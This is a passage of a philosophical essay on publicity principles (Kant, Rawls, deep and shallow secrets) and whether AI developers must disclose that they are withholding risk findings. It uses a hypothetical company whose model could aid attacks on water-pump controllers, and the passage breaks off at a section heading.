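# The publicity condition and openness about withheld AI risk information

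## What a company keeps secret, and whether it says so

Publicity, in moral and political philosophy, is the idea that people with power over others should act on rules they could openly acknowledge. Immanuel Kant made it a test for particular policies, John Rawls made it a condition on principles of justice, and the political theorist Dennis Thompson made it a requirement that officials decide openly what they will keep secret. The idea bears on companies that develop artificial intelligence because they learn things about their own models that outsiders would want to know, such as that a model can help someone attack a power grid or that it misbehaved during a test. They publish some of this and withhold the rest. Some of the withholding seems right, since a description of a new attack is useful to attackers. It is less settled whether a company that rightly withholds something must also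 announce that it is doing so.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Dunmore is three weeks from releasing a new model. Its testers find that the model can guide a person with ordinary engineering training through an attack on the controllers that run municipal water pumps. The attack works on a replica the testers built. Dunmore can train the model to refuse such requests, but the testers expect that a determined user will sometimes get around the refusals. Eleven people know this. Dunmore is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and lawmakers in its home state are debating a bill on AI testing.

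Dunmore could publish everything, including the transcripts and the flaw in the controllers. It could publish a notice saying that it has found a capability relevant to attacks on infrastructure and is withholding the details because they would help attackers. Or it could release the model and say nothing.

### The layers of a secret

Dunmore can be open or secret about four separate things: the content (the test result and the method of attack behind it), the fact that it is withholding something, its reason for withholding it, and any general rule it has for what its staff should publish and what they should keep back.

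A company can easily keep information secret while being open about its rule for doing so. The United States government publishes its rules for classifying documents. As the legal scholar David Pozen points out in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), this lets citizens know how a secret is produced without knowing what it contains. Dunmore could likewise have announced a year ago that it never releases details that would materially help an attacker, and then kept quiet about the pumps.

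Anthropic and OpenAI did the opposite in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). They disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they were not publishing their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They gave no general rule or explicit reason for withholding this information, but they mentioned in the same sentence that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security, which suggests that the reason was security.

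According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), an authority applying freedom-of-information law may be unable to give its exact reason for refusing a document without revealing the document's contents. Dunmore would have the same problem if it explained that it was protecting the owners of one particular brand of pump controller.

A rule for withholding information can also be secret, and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that it sometimes should be. He held that an action that would be wrong if done openly could be right if done secretly, and that this opinion should itself be kept comparatively secret. If Dunmore followed Sidgwick, it would hide both the pump result and its policy of hiding such results. Under Kant's formula, an action affecting others' rights is wrong if its maxim could not withstand publicity. This formula applies to the policy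 and leaves room for keeping the result secret.

### Deep and shallow secrets

The usual terms for the second layer, the fact of withholding, come from private law. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced them in *Legal Secrets* (1988), a study of when common-law courts let one party keep information from another. A secret is shallow if the person who lacks the information knows or suspects that there is something to find out, and deep if the possibility never occurs to her. Pozen gives the example of an employee whose boss has held a closed-door meeting about her work. The secret is shallow if she knows about the meeting but not what people said there, and deep if she has no idea that anyone met.

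The difference matters because a person can act on a suspicion. The employee can ask, start looking for another job, or decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The target of a deep secret can't make any of these choices, because they don't suspect that anything is being kept from them.

Gary Marx's review of *Legal Secrets* describes two cases in which the law treated silence differently. A seller committed fraud by not telling the buyer that a house had no water between seven in the evening and seven in the morning. But a tobacco buyer in New Orleans was within his rights to keep quiet about a newly signed peace treaty that would greatly raise the price. Under Scheppele's theory, which is based on the rules people would consent to live under, disclosure should prevail when the person kept from knowing a secret does not suspect it, or when one side can get the information much more easily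 than the other. The two cases fit this fairly well. A house buyer who finds the water running during the day has no reason to suspect that it stops at night, whereas a merchant selling in wartime knows that news of peace would move the price and can look for it. Scheppele would also relax these rules where applying them strictly would do someone great harm.

A town that drinks the water from those pumps is like the house buyer, except that it has no dealings with Dunmore. Scheppele's cases are all disputes between two parties before a judge, usually over a transaction. Her theory therefore gives a reason to worry about Dunmore's silence, but it doesn't show that the town has any claim against the company.

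The claim is easier to find in writing about governments. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson adopted the distinction between deep secrets and secrets that citizens know exist. They argued that citizens who know of a secret can at least challenge its keepers and demand disclosure, while a deep secret leaves them, in a phrase Pozen quotes, "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers". Their example was the radiation experiments the United States government ran on human subjects during the Second World War.

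Pozen finds the example harder to classify than it looks. Everyone in wartime America knew that the government was keeping military secrets, so the experiments were a shallow secret if described as "secret war work," but they were a very deep one if described as "radiation experiments on human beings." He has no general rule for choosing the right description, but he thinks it helps to consider effective notice, meaning whether what people already knew had prepared them for what the officials were concealing.

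AI companies could exploit the same ambiguity. Dunmore might argue that its secret is already shallow, because anyone who follows the field knows that developers test for dangerous capabilities and don't publish everything they find. The argument fails by Pozen's standard, because that vague awareness wouldn't lead anyone to expect that a model on sale can help shut off a town's water. In April 2025, by contrast, outsiders knew which model's results they lacked from Google and could press the company for them. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card, the document in which a developer gives safety information, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a spokesperson confirmed that testing had taken place and called a report "forthcoming".

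Few secrets are wholly deep or wholly shallow, so Pozen places them on a scale between the two. A secret's depth depends on how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they know.

Dunmore's secret is deepest when only its eleven insiders know it. If they tell the lawyers, the board and the sales staff, perhaps sixty people know, but the secret is barely shallower because all sixty have an interest in a smooth release. Telling a single official at a government security agency makes more difference, because that official has a different job. Pozen gives the example of an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. A handful of Justice Department lawyers who hear of the plot may change the outcome, because their job is to enforce the law. If Dunmore briefs the government but tells the public nothing, its secret is near the middle of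 the scale, where Pozen puts programs that the executive branch reveals to the other branches but not to citizens.

A public notice makes the secret shallow, meaning that outsiders know something is being withheld, but how much they learn depends on the wording. A town learns almost nothing from "we have withheld some test results." If the company instead writes "we have withheld results on attacks against water systems," the town's engineers learn that they should check their controllers, but an attacker also learns where to look.

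Pozen also considers whether outsiders learn of a secret while they can still influence what its keepers do. He would count the assassination plot as a deep secret even if the public learned of it straight after the killing. For Dunmore, the chance to influence the decision ends roughly on release day, so a full notice six months later might help the town less than a vague one beforehand.

Pozen wrote about governments, but some of what he says applies more strongly to companies. Rival parties in Congress have an incentive to expose each other. He notes that the executive branch has no such built-in pressure toward openness, and the same is true of Dunmore.

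The phrase "deep secret" has another meaning in trade secret law. *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets* (Dreyfuss, 2024) defines deep secrets as information that social welfare requires but that never comes out by the ordinary routes, such as reverse engineering. One example is the know-how for making crucial medical supplies. Outsiders may be aware that such know-how exists, so a secret can be deep in Dreyfuss's sense but shallow in Scheppele's.

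### Why a company withholds

Pozen reads Scheppele as suggesting that someone who hides something, and also hides the fact that they are hiding it, may well be acting in bad faith. Pozen offers the surprise birthday party as a counterexample. Hiding a secret's existence is at best a clue to motive, and a company's motives for withholding information fall roughly into three groups.

A company has a hazard reason for secrecy when someone could use the content to do harm. The cryptographic findings of December 2026 are a clear example, though Anthropic's earlier conduct suggests that it does not withhold all such findings. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two other attacks and notes that neither affected any system then in production.

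A company has a reaction reason for secrecy when it wants to avoid the likely response of the public, customers or lawmakers. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the damage AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. OpenAI disputes their account and says it only expanded the team's scope, according to the story as carried in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. If the sources are right, OpenAI's hesitation had nothing to do with hazard, since a forecast of job losses can't help anyone build a weapon.

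Reaction reasons need not be selfish. Pozen imagines a public health agency that discovers an unknown virus and keeps quiet for a time, because it cannot yet judge the danger and fears causing panic. Such reactions do happen. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had unsettled markets.

One commercial reason for secrecy is that publishing would help rivals. Fortune (2026) cited an earlier Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, with competitors in mind.

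A company can have several of these reasons for withholding the same information. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which covers the same Financial Times report, cites researchers who said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. That could be a commercial reason or a reaction reason, and is probably both. Dunmore has all three kinds of reason. Its transcripts would teach an attacker, its test rig would save a rival months of work, and the news would alarm investors and the sponsors of the bill. The reasons overlap because a more capable model gives attackers, rivals and legislators more to be interested in. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were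 sound while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. That same week, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which was relevant to both investors and governments.

Outsiders have trouble telling why a company is keeping something secret. In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan describe the same difficulty in trade secret law. They say the law should protect socially useful secrets and expose those that hide dangerous conduct, but that the two are very hard to tell apart.

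The reasons differ in how much they justify hiding. A hazard reason usually supports withholding only the content, because an attacker gains little from learning that Dunmore has kept some results back. A reaction reason also supports hiding the fact that anything was withheld, because the legislators would react to the notice itself. A commercial reason can go either way, since a rival sometimes profits just from learning that something is possible. So if Dunmore has an ordinary hazard reason for withholding the content but doesn't disclose that it is withholding anything, it probably has another reason for its silence. Pozen makes a similar argument about candor in government. Officials who want to speak freely need to know that their words will stay private, but they don't need to keep the meeting itself secret. Everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court confer in private,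 and this doesn't seem to undermine their deliberations.

### Silence and falsehood

Saying nothing is different from saying something false. If Dunmore releases its model with a report stating that tests found no serious risk to infrastructure, it has lied, even if it has good reasons to withhold the content. A report that listed the results for nine kinds of attack and left out the tenth would contain only true sentences, but it would still mislead, because most readers would take the list to be complete. It would also deepen the secret by giving readers who might have wondered about other attacks a reason not to. Pozen likewise expects programs that officials protect with cover stories to fall toward the deep end of his scale.

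Silence can sometimes amount to deception. The house seller told no lie, but staying silent was still fraud, presumably because buyers assume a house has water at night. If people came to assume that a developer would announce any finding as serious as Dunmore's, then by staying silent Dunmore would in effect be telling them it had found nothing. How far they can assume that depends on what companies have promised and what they usually do.

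Lies and half-truths aside, suppose that Dunmore's hazard reason is sufficient by itself, so that an informed outsider who saw everything would agree that publishing the content would do more harm than good. Does Dunmore still owe notice that it is withholding something? One view is that the hazard reason settles this too, because a notice is just more information and Dunmore may weigh the harm of releasing it as it weighed the rest. The opposing view is that the hazard reason justifies withholding only the content, and that the people who bear the risk are still entitled to know that someone has made this decision for them. Thompson's second-order publicity similarly requires governments to decide openly, and defend, what they keep secret.

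## Kant's publicity test applied to rules for withholding

Kant set out his publicity test in 1795, in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, an essay on how states could end war. The appendix deals with conflicts between politics and morality, which Kant wanted to settle without relying on the facts of each case. He proposed that any action affecting the rights of other people is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. If Dunmore's silence about the water pumps fails this test, it is wrong however good the reasons for keeping the attack itself secret. If it passes, the town may still have a complaint on other grounds.

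### What the formula covers

The formula applies only to actions that affect other people's rights. Kant means outward acts through which one person's choices can restrict another's freedom. Dunmore is withholding a test result and is about to release the model, which an attacker could use to leave a town without water. The test should therefore cover the release and the silence together. Withholding the result hardly looks like an act that affects rights by itself. If Dunmore shelved the model and told nobody why, it would be much harder to say whose rights it had affected. Kant's examples involve rulers, subjects and states, but the formula's wording does not exempt companies.

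A maxim is the rule someone acts on, including its purpose, so it has the form "I will do this in order to bring about that." Dunmore therefore has to be able to publish its rule for withholding, but it doesn't have to be able to publish the transcripts. Axel Gosseries and Tom Parr add in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the agent's actual motives can stay private too. The legal philosopher David Luban seems stricter in *The Publicity Principle* (1996). On his version, I should ask whether I could still get away with an action if the public knew what I was doing and why.

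The difference matters to Dunmore, which has hazard, commercial and reaction reasons for withholding. If its motives don't count, it might submit to the test a respectable maxim that mentions attackers and leaves out investors. One check is to ask whether Dunmore would still keep quiet if the hazard were gone. If it would, its rule is not only about attackers.

Kant gives two signs that a maxim is incompatible with publicity. Revealing it might defeat its purpose, so that the plan can succeed only in secret. Or admitting to it might provoke everyone's opposition, which Kant thinks could happen only because the maxim threatens everyone with injustice. He treats the two signs as one. *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* (2009), a post in a blog series on Kant, separates them and notes that needing secrecy is doubtful evidence of injustice by itself, since secret agents in combat need it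 too. Kant's examples nevertheless rely mostly on the first sign, which commentators call self-frustration.

Kant calls the publicity test an experiment of pure reason, and anyone can run it alone without publishing anything. Novak (2025), in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*, cites the political theorist Simone Chambers on how odd this is for a test of publicity. The public in the experiment is also imaginary. The Kant scholar Kevin Davis takes it to consist of rational people who demand only respect for everyone's rights. A real public might applaud an unjust policy or be too busy to notice it.

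Kant says that the test only identifies what is unjust, because someone with clearly superior power has no need to hide his plans. A dictator can announce an unjust policy and then carry it out, so passing the test doesn't show that a policy is just. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity*, Davis thinks that a maxim that passes is also right. Kant's remark about superior power seems to rule that out.

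### How publicity defeats a maxim

One of Kant's examples is rebellion against a tyrant. He grants that the tyrant has violated the people's rights and that deposing him would do him no injustice. He then asks whether the people, when founding a state, would dare to announce that they will revolt in some circumstances. If they wrote this into the constitution, they would be claiming lawful power over their ruler, so he would not be the ruler. Kant thinks a state needs a ruler whom nobody may lawfully coerce, so announcing the maxim would make it impossible to found the state. The rebels would have to keep their maxim secret, and Kant concludes that rebellion is wrong. The ruler, however, can announce that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, because he is strong enough to do it even if they have been warned.

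In another example, a small state lies between two parts of a larger one, and the larger one wants to absorb it to join up its territory. Kant says that the larger state can't announce this policy without defeating it, because other small states would unite early or rival powers would fight over the small state. This example depends much less on Kant's theory of the state than the rebellion example does. People who would lose from a plan hear about it and take steps to stop it, and they could do the same with a company's plan.

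Kant ends the appendix with an affirmative formula, under which every maxim that needs publicity to achieve its end agrees with both right and politics. He argues that a policy that works only when the public knows about it must serve something the public wants, and must respect people's rights, or they wouldn't trust it. Kant put off any fuller explanation and, as Novak notes, never gave one. Unlike the negative formula, the affirmative formula provides a way to approve a maxim. *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* argues that Kant's readers should rely on the affirmative formula instead of the negative one, which can never assure justice.

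Some policies on AI risk fit the affirmative formula well. Suppose Dunmore had a rule of warning the operators of vulnerable equipment so that they could protect it. The rule would achieve nothing unless the operators knew about it and acted on the warnings. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) makes the similar point that wider defences against dangerous uses of the technology, including research into countermeasures, depend on public awareness.

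But the formula only approves policies of this kind and doesn't condemn a company that has none. It may also approve too much, since Kant's ruler presumably needs his subjects to hear about the executions for the threat to deter them. A company that announces a dangerous finding to impress investors is a different case. It has to make the announcement public but keep its maxim secret, because investors would discount the warnings if they knew the company issued them to raise its share price.

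### Three rules for withholding

Applying the test to Dunmore means writing down its rule, including the purpose, and asking whether the rule would still achieve that purpose if everyone knew it. Dunmore's rule might be "We withhold the details of an attack until defences exist, so that nobody can use them in the meantime."

Once this rule is public, attackers know that Dunmore may be holding details of attacks and won't release them while the attacks still work. They already had a reason to look for those details, and the rule doesn't help them carry anything out. The people who run the pumps know that their equipment may have a flaw they haven't heard about, so they can ask Dunmore for a private briefing or spend more on manual backups. The rule still serves its purpose when everyone knows about it, and it is hard to find anyone with a reasonable objection, since even the town would rather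 that attackers didn't have the instructions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists security among the values that people often set against transparency, because openness may reveal vulnerabilities.

The rule about attack details therefore passes the test, partly because it allows withholding only "until defences exist". Without that limit, Dunmore could withhold the details for ever, and operators whose equipment stayed broken would have good reason to resist.

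Dunmore might instead have a rule about regulation: "We withhold results that would lead lawmakers to regulate us, so that we stay unregulated." If the legislators debating the testing bill learn of this rule, they can no longer tell whether a clean report means that the model is safe or that Dunmore left out the bad results. They can demand the missing results or write the bill as if those results are bad. Dunmore could hardly object that answering would be too much work, because companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes. Either way, the company gets the regulation it was trying to avoid, perhaps in a harsher form. The rule fails the publicity test for the same reason as the plan to absorb the small state.

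The last candidate rule is "We withhold news that would frighten people, so that they stay calm." Suppose this rule is public and the taps run dry for an hour because of an ordinary burst main. Residents who know the rule have reason to wonder about the cause. If Dunmore assures them that its model was not involved, they will remember that it would say so even if the model were the cause. The rule may well leave them more nervous than the news would have.

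How badly the rule about fear fails depends on how long the information is withheld. Dunmore could announce that it holds alarming results for five days while a second team checks them, and then publishes them. People could accept that, because they would know that they would hear of any alarming result within five days. Pozen's imaginary health agency, which keeps quiet about a new virus until it can judge the danger, could probably announce a similar rule.

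### How much detail belongs in a maxim

Kant doesn't say how specific a maxim should be, and the result of the test can depend on it. Gosseries and Parr give the example of a police operation against the mafia. If the police publish a maxim that includes the date, the mafiosi will hide that day and the operation will fail. The operation is then unjust by the standard of self-frustration, which nobody believes. Dunmore's rule about attack details can fail the test in the same way if Dunmore words it too narrowly. If the maxim is to say nothing about one named brand of pump controller until October, attackers who read it will learn which equipment to study and how long they have.

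A company can also word its rule so loosely that publicity could never frustrate it. Dunmore could announce "We publish what it is responsible to publish" without offending anyone, and keep hiding results from lawmakers. Gosseries and Parr show how easy this is with the example of a court system that aims at peace but lets people believe it aims at justice, because they then accept its decisions more readily. Publishing this maxim might defeat it. But the courts could publish a broader maxim, of letting people mistake one legitimate goal for another whenever that serves the goal best, without defeating it. Without guidance on how to word the rule, the test will condemn either far too much or almost nothing.

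*The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* responds to the mafia example by arguing that the date of the raid doesn't belong in the maxim. The police could announce in general terms that they were going to raid the mafia, and the announcement might even make the mafia more cautious. Novak defends diplomats in a similar way. They often couldn't reveal each concession during a negotiation without losing it, but they can say openly that they make concessions to reach an agreement.

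These replies suggest that a maxim should leave out any detail that could change without changing the decision. The police would have been just as willing to raid on a Thursday, so their maxim need not mention the day. Dunmore would have withheld the method whichever company made the controllers, so its maxim need not mention the brand. But if Dunmore would have published the same results in a state with no bill pending, the maxim must mention the lawmakers.

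The wording of the rule should also include the release. A fuller version would be: "We release the model before anyone has fixed the controllers, and we say nothing, so that we keep our launch date." Towns and pump operators who knew this would try to delay the launch, and might succeed. The rule about attack details passed the test partly because it left out the release. This way of settling the wording exposes such omissions fairly well, but only to someone who knows what would have changed Dunmore's mind. An outsider who sees the vague version can't tell what is missing.

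### Rules that nobody can resist

Some maxims survive publicity only because the people they harm can't do anything about them. Kant assumed that a large state couldn't announce its plan to absorb a small one, because others would step in. Gosseries and Parr point out that a large state sometimes knows that nobody will, and they give Cuba and Chechnya as examples. It can then publish its maxim and go ahead. Kant also considers small states that want to band together and attack a growing neighbour before it attacks them. If they announced this, the neighbour would strike first, so their maxim fails the test. Whatever one thinks of pre-emptive war, it is strange that strength alone should decide which of these states can pass.

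A company could benefit in the same way. Suppose Dunmore's software runs the state's hospitals and tax office, and the state couldn't replace it for years. Dunmore could openly tell the legislature that it hides results that might lead to regulation, and the legislators might decide they had better tolerate it. The rule about regulation would then pass Kant's test, although only Dunmore's bargaining position has changed.

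Kant saw the difficulty in relations between states. He answered that right among states requires a common legal order, which he thought only a peaceful federation could supply. For Dunmore, the equivalent would be a legislature strong enough to govern it, which this version of the state lacks. One could also insist on Davis's ideal public, since rational people who cared about everyone's rights would reject the rule about regulation however powerful the company was. But an ideal public judges the rule and doesn't take defensive measures, so, as Gosseries and Parr observe, self-frustration no longer has any role. The test then becomes whether reasonable people would accept the rule, and it is unclear what the thought experiment about publicity adds.

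### Luban's repair

The question underlying both faults is why a maxim's failure when made public should be a sign of injustice at all. Kant gives no real answer, and only compares his principle to an axiom, which is certain without proof. Luban suggests that the failure counts against a maxim only if whatever causes it rests at least partly on morally justified grounds, and Gosseries and Parr call this suggestion sound. Mafiosi who go into hiding when a raid is announced have no such grounds, so the raid's failure is not evidence that it is unjust.

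Luban's condition permits the rule about attack details even in its clumsy form, which names the brand and the month. Publishing that maxim would defeat it, but only because attackers would take advantage, which they have no right to do. Dunmore can therefore defend a legitimate secret without stating the maxim at exactly the right level of generality.

The rule about regulation still fails. Legislators who learn that a product can help someone shut off a town's water have good reason to consider regulating it. Dunmore might object that they would overreact, or that a rival had drafted the bill, but the rule would fail even if this were true. Luban requires only that the grounds be partly justified, and a legislature with mixed motives meets that condition.

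The rule about fear is harder to judge. If the news led people to trample one another in a supermarket, Dunmore could reasonably say that this sort of frustration shouldn't count, but if it led them to store water or press the utility for manual valves, they would be acting sensibly. The test, however, concerns publishing the rule rather than the news. Publishing the rule would defeat it by creating distrust, and people are entirely justified in distrusting a company that admits to hiding bad news from them. The open-ended rule therefore fails, and the five-day version passes as long as people don't need to act during those five days.

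Luban's condition helps only with maxims that the original test wrongly condemned. It is used to decide which frustrations to ignore, so it doesn't help with a maxim that meets no resistance because it is very vague or has overwhelming power behind it. One could extend the idea by asking whether people who understood the rule and had the power to resist it would be justified in doing so. The rule about regulation would then fail, however much the state depended on Dunmore.

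The repaired test now depends mostly on a judgement about what is morally justified, although Kant had promised a criterion that was easy to apply. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Gosseries raises a related worry about whether the idea of publicity can be enriched and still serve as an independent test of maxims. The repaired test still seems worth running, because Dunmore has to name the people whose reaction would defeat its rule and say whether they would be right to react that way.

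### Whether the test requires a notice

Dunmore can check privately that its rule about attack details passes the test. Davis concludes more generally, in a passage that Novak quotes, that Kant "actually permits extreme degrees of secrecy and suppression in politics". But hiding the fact that one is withholding something is a separate decision with its own maxim, which could be "When we withhold the details of an attack, we also say nothing about having found one."

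Whether this rule passes depends on its purpose. If Dunmore is silent because any announcement would lead attackers to the flaw, it could safely publish the rule, since attackers would learn only that Dunmore sometimes keeps quiet, not when. Gosseries and Parr reach much the same result for the Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. But if Dunmore is silent so that towns, buyers and legislators won't react, publishing the rule would defeat its purpose, mostly by prompting reactions that are justified. A vague notice would hardly help attackers, so Dunmore is probably silent for this second reason. If so, its silence is wrong by Kant's test with Luban's repair.

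Ruling out this silence comes close to requiring a notice, because a company with no acceptable reason for hiding a decision will often have to reveal it. But it does not always require one. A company that simply failed to announce its decision has no policy of concealment to test, even though the town knows no more than if it had one.

Zinkin (2016) argues in *Making the Ideal Real* that Kant's moral philosophy contains a duty not to keep our maxims secret. This duty would require actual publicity, which is much more demanding than the hypothetical test. But it still concerns maxims, so Dunmore could meet it by publishing its general rule on attack details a year before anyone tested a pump, and then saying nothing when the result came in.

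*Publicity (II)* (2009), a later post on the same blog, lists *What Is Enlightenment?* and the *Doctrine of Right* among the places where Kant discusses publicity beyond the two formulas. Chambers argues that Kant had good reasons to value actual publicity whenever it was possible. Luban adds the practical reason that officials are more likely to make policies that could withstand publicity if they expect the policies to face it.

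He also objects to officials who conceal their justification for secrecy, because they hide that they have given themselves permission, and nobody can check them. Dunmore's eleven insiders are in much the same situation. They wrote the rule, chose its wording, and decided whether other people's anger would be justified. A notice would let someone else question those decisions, but Kant's formula doesn't require that anyone else have the chance.

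## Rawls's publicity condition, and whether it binds a private company

Dunmore could run Kant's test privately and pass it without any outsider learning that it has a rule for withholding information. The American political philosopher John Rawls had a stricter idea of publicity. In the society he describes, people actually know the principles they live under, and each of them knows that the others know. By that standard, Dunmore would have to publish its rule. But Rawls was writing about constitutions and economic systems, so it takes some argument to apply his standard to a company that sells software.

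### Knowing that others know

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. In this situation, which he calls the original position, nobody knows whether they are rich or poor or what talents they have, so nobody can slant the principles in their own favour. Rawls puts five formal constraints on the principles they can choose from. One of these is publicity, which means that the people choosing assume everyone will know as much about the principles as if everyone had agreed to them.

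Rawls points out that everyone might understand and follow a principle without realising that the others did too. Suppose Dunmore writes to forty water utilities, each under a confidentiality agreement, and tells them that it withholds the details of attacks until defences exist. All forty know the rule, but none knows that the others do. A manager at one utility who wants them all to request a joint briefing can't suggest it to the others without breaking her agreement. If Dunmore puts the rule on its website, she can call the other utilities and suggest it.

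The same idea appears in Rawls's account of institutions, which he treats as public systems of rules. Each participant knows what the rules demand of him and of the others, and knows that the others know this and know that he knows it. Rawls admits that real institutions don't always work this way and calls the publicity of rules a simplifying assumption. When the assumption holds, people know what conduct to expect from one another.

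A company can pass Kant's test just by being too powerful to resist. Another of Rawls's five constraints fixes this fault. It requires principles to rank conflicting claims, and Rawls doesn't accept a ranking based on who can threaten whom. He says people adopt principles of justice so that they don't have to settle their claims by force and cunning. Dunmore's bargaining position would therefore not strengthen its claims.

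Rawls thinks that only the reasonableness of his whole theory can justify its constraints, including publicity. He doesn't say that a secret principle is a contradiction in terms, so anyone who wants to apply publicity to Dunmore has to give reasons for it.

### Three levels of publicity

Rawls (2005) distinguishes three levels of publicity in *Political Liberalism*. They concern the principles themselves, the general beliefs behind them, and their full justification. Each level can be restated as something people would have to know about Dunmore's rule.

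Publicity at the level of principles means that citizens accept the same principles, know that others accept them, and have good grounds for believing that their institutions follow them. Dunmore could meet part of this condition by publishing its rule for withholding results. It would be harder to give people grounds to believe that it follows the rule. A resident who reads the website can't tell whether Dunmore withholds only the details of attacks or also anything that embarrasses it. Publishing an annual count of withheld results, sorted by reason, might help without drawing attention to any single result.

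The next level covers the general beliefs that support the principles, and the methods of inquiry people can use to check them. Dunmore's rule depends on beliefs about how much a written method helps an attacker, how often users get past a model's refusals, and how long utilities take to repair a controller. People would also have to know how its testers decide that a result is dangerous. Rawls expects such beliefs to come from common sense and uncontroversial science. That standard is hard to meet here, because experts disagree about AI risk and companies hold some of the evidence. Dunmore's best evidence for the rule might be the transcripts that the rule tells it to withhold. It could partly address this by publishing an attack that no longer works and showing how much the details would have helped someone when it did.

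The last level is the full justification. Rawls doesn't expect most citizens to work through it, but it has to be available to anyone who wants to. Dunmore would have to explain why it may release the model before anyone has fixed the pumps, and why it should make that decision instead of the utilities or the state. If its argument relies on a delay letting a less careful rival get ahead, it has to say so in public, where the rival can dispute it. Dunmore's actual motives can stay private, as Gosseries and Parr think they can under Kant's test, but only if the justification works without them.

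Rawls hopes that a society that reaches all three levels of publicity will not need ideology, which he takes, following Marx, to mean false beliefs that keep institutions running. A town that stays calm only because it wrongly assumes that Dunmore's tests found nothing is relying on a false belief in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

Dunmore could meet all three levels and still keep the transcripts secret, because they record one finding, and the condition applies to principles and the general case for them. It isn't clear that Dunmore would also have to announce each result it withholds. But it would have to publish the rule and the reasons for it, and give outsiders some way to judge whether it follows the rule.

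### Why rules should be public

Gosseries and Parr, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collect three defences of public rules from Rawls and his followers. One appeals to political autonomy. People have an interest in understanding the constraints they live under and in being able to endorse them freely. They can't do this if they don't know what the rules require or whether others follow them. A resident who has never heard of Dunmore's rule can't endorse it or object to it.

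Some critics doubt that political autonomy matters this much. They mainly object to a different doctrine of Rawls's, public reason, which requires citizens to justify political power only with reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. The critics complain that this makes people leave out good arguments. Publishing a rule doesn't make anyone leave anything out, so the complaint is weaker against the publicity condition.

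Another defence of publicity appeals to civic friendship, the good that citizens share when they uphold fair terms of cooperation together and can see one another doing so. Gosseries and Parr compare these citizens to the members of an orchestra, who would miss something if they couldn't hear each other play. This defence applies poorly to Dunmore, because the town and the company aren't engaged in anything together, and the residents would probably be content if the company left them alone.

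The remaining defence is stability. People tend to support arrangements that they can see are just, so arrangements with visible rules should last longer. The argument is purely instrumental, and Gosseries and Parr add that stability is worth having only if the arrangement is just. The argument does apply to companies. Suppose someone leaks the pump result. If Dunmore had published its rule, people could see that it had done what it said it would. Otherwise they would wonder what else it had left out of its reports, and might well wonder about other developers too.

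### Good faith and assurance

To serve as a public standard, a principle has to be clear enough that people can find out what it requires of them and others can tell how far they comply. "We withhold whatever would do more harm than good to publish" does badly on both counts. Nobody outside Dunmore could weigh the harm against the good, and the people inside would mostly be guessing. Rawls similarly objects to principles that distribute welfare because nobody can measure welfare accurately enough to apply them.

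The political philosopher G. A. Cohen denied that principles of justice need to meet this standard. Gosseries and Parr retell two of his examples. In the first, a husband refuses to do the washing-up because his back hurts. To know whether he is doing his fair share, one would have to know how bad the pain is and compare everything else he and his wife do around the house. Nobody can do this precisely, but that is no reason to give up the principle that men should do their share of the housework. In the second, everyone in wartime Britain was supposed to "do his bit", although nobody could have said exactly how much that was. Cohen thought it was enough for people across society to make a reasonably effective effort in good faith.

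Dunmore could make the same argument. It sincerely tries to withhold only what would help attackers, it can't specify in advance exactly what that includes, and it asks for the trust that people gave their neighbours during the war.

Defenders of public rules can reply that good faith is enough when the burden of complying is small compared with the good it does. As the burden grows relative to the benefit, it matters more that people know what they owe and can see that others are doing their part. Without a clear standard, a conscientious person may give up more than morality requires, for instance by taking a gruelling job when she was entitled to choose a more pleasant one. Someone who makes a large sacrifice can also reasonably want to know that she isn't being exploited by people who make none. Gosseries and Parr concede that the reply doesn't settle cases where burdens and benefits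 are about equal, and that nobody has explained exactly how it relates to the three defences.

Taken literally, this reply supports Cohen's position in cases of catastrophic risk. It allows good faith in the war, where the stakes were extremely high, precisely because the reward was so large compared with the sacrifices. Preventing a catastrophe is also an enormous reward, and the cost to Dunmore of a late launch looks small by comparison. The case for assurance therefore can't rest on high stakes alone.

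A better reason is that Britain needed a good-faith effort only from most people. It could win the war with a fair number of shirkers, but one developer that cheats, or honestly misjudges a result, may be enough for a dangerous model to cause the disaster. The town therefore gains little from knowing that most developers are sincere. The British also wanted to win the war, whereas the people who decide what Dunmore publishes stand to make money from the launch.

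Rival developers need assurance for the reason given in the reply. If Dunmore holds its model back for two months while the utilities make repairs, it may lose customers to a company that wouldn't have waited. Dunmore can fairly ask for evidence that its rivals would wait too.

Cohen still seems right about precision. Dunmore shouldn't abandon a rule against publishing "details that would materially help an attacker" because some cases are hard to classify. Cohen is much less convincing about whether others need to be able to check that Dunmore follows the rule. The residents can live with a somewhat vague rule if someone they have reason to trust can check this.

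### From the basic structure to a company

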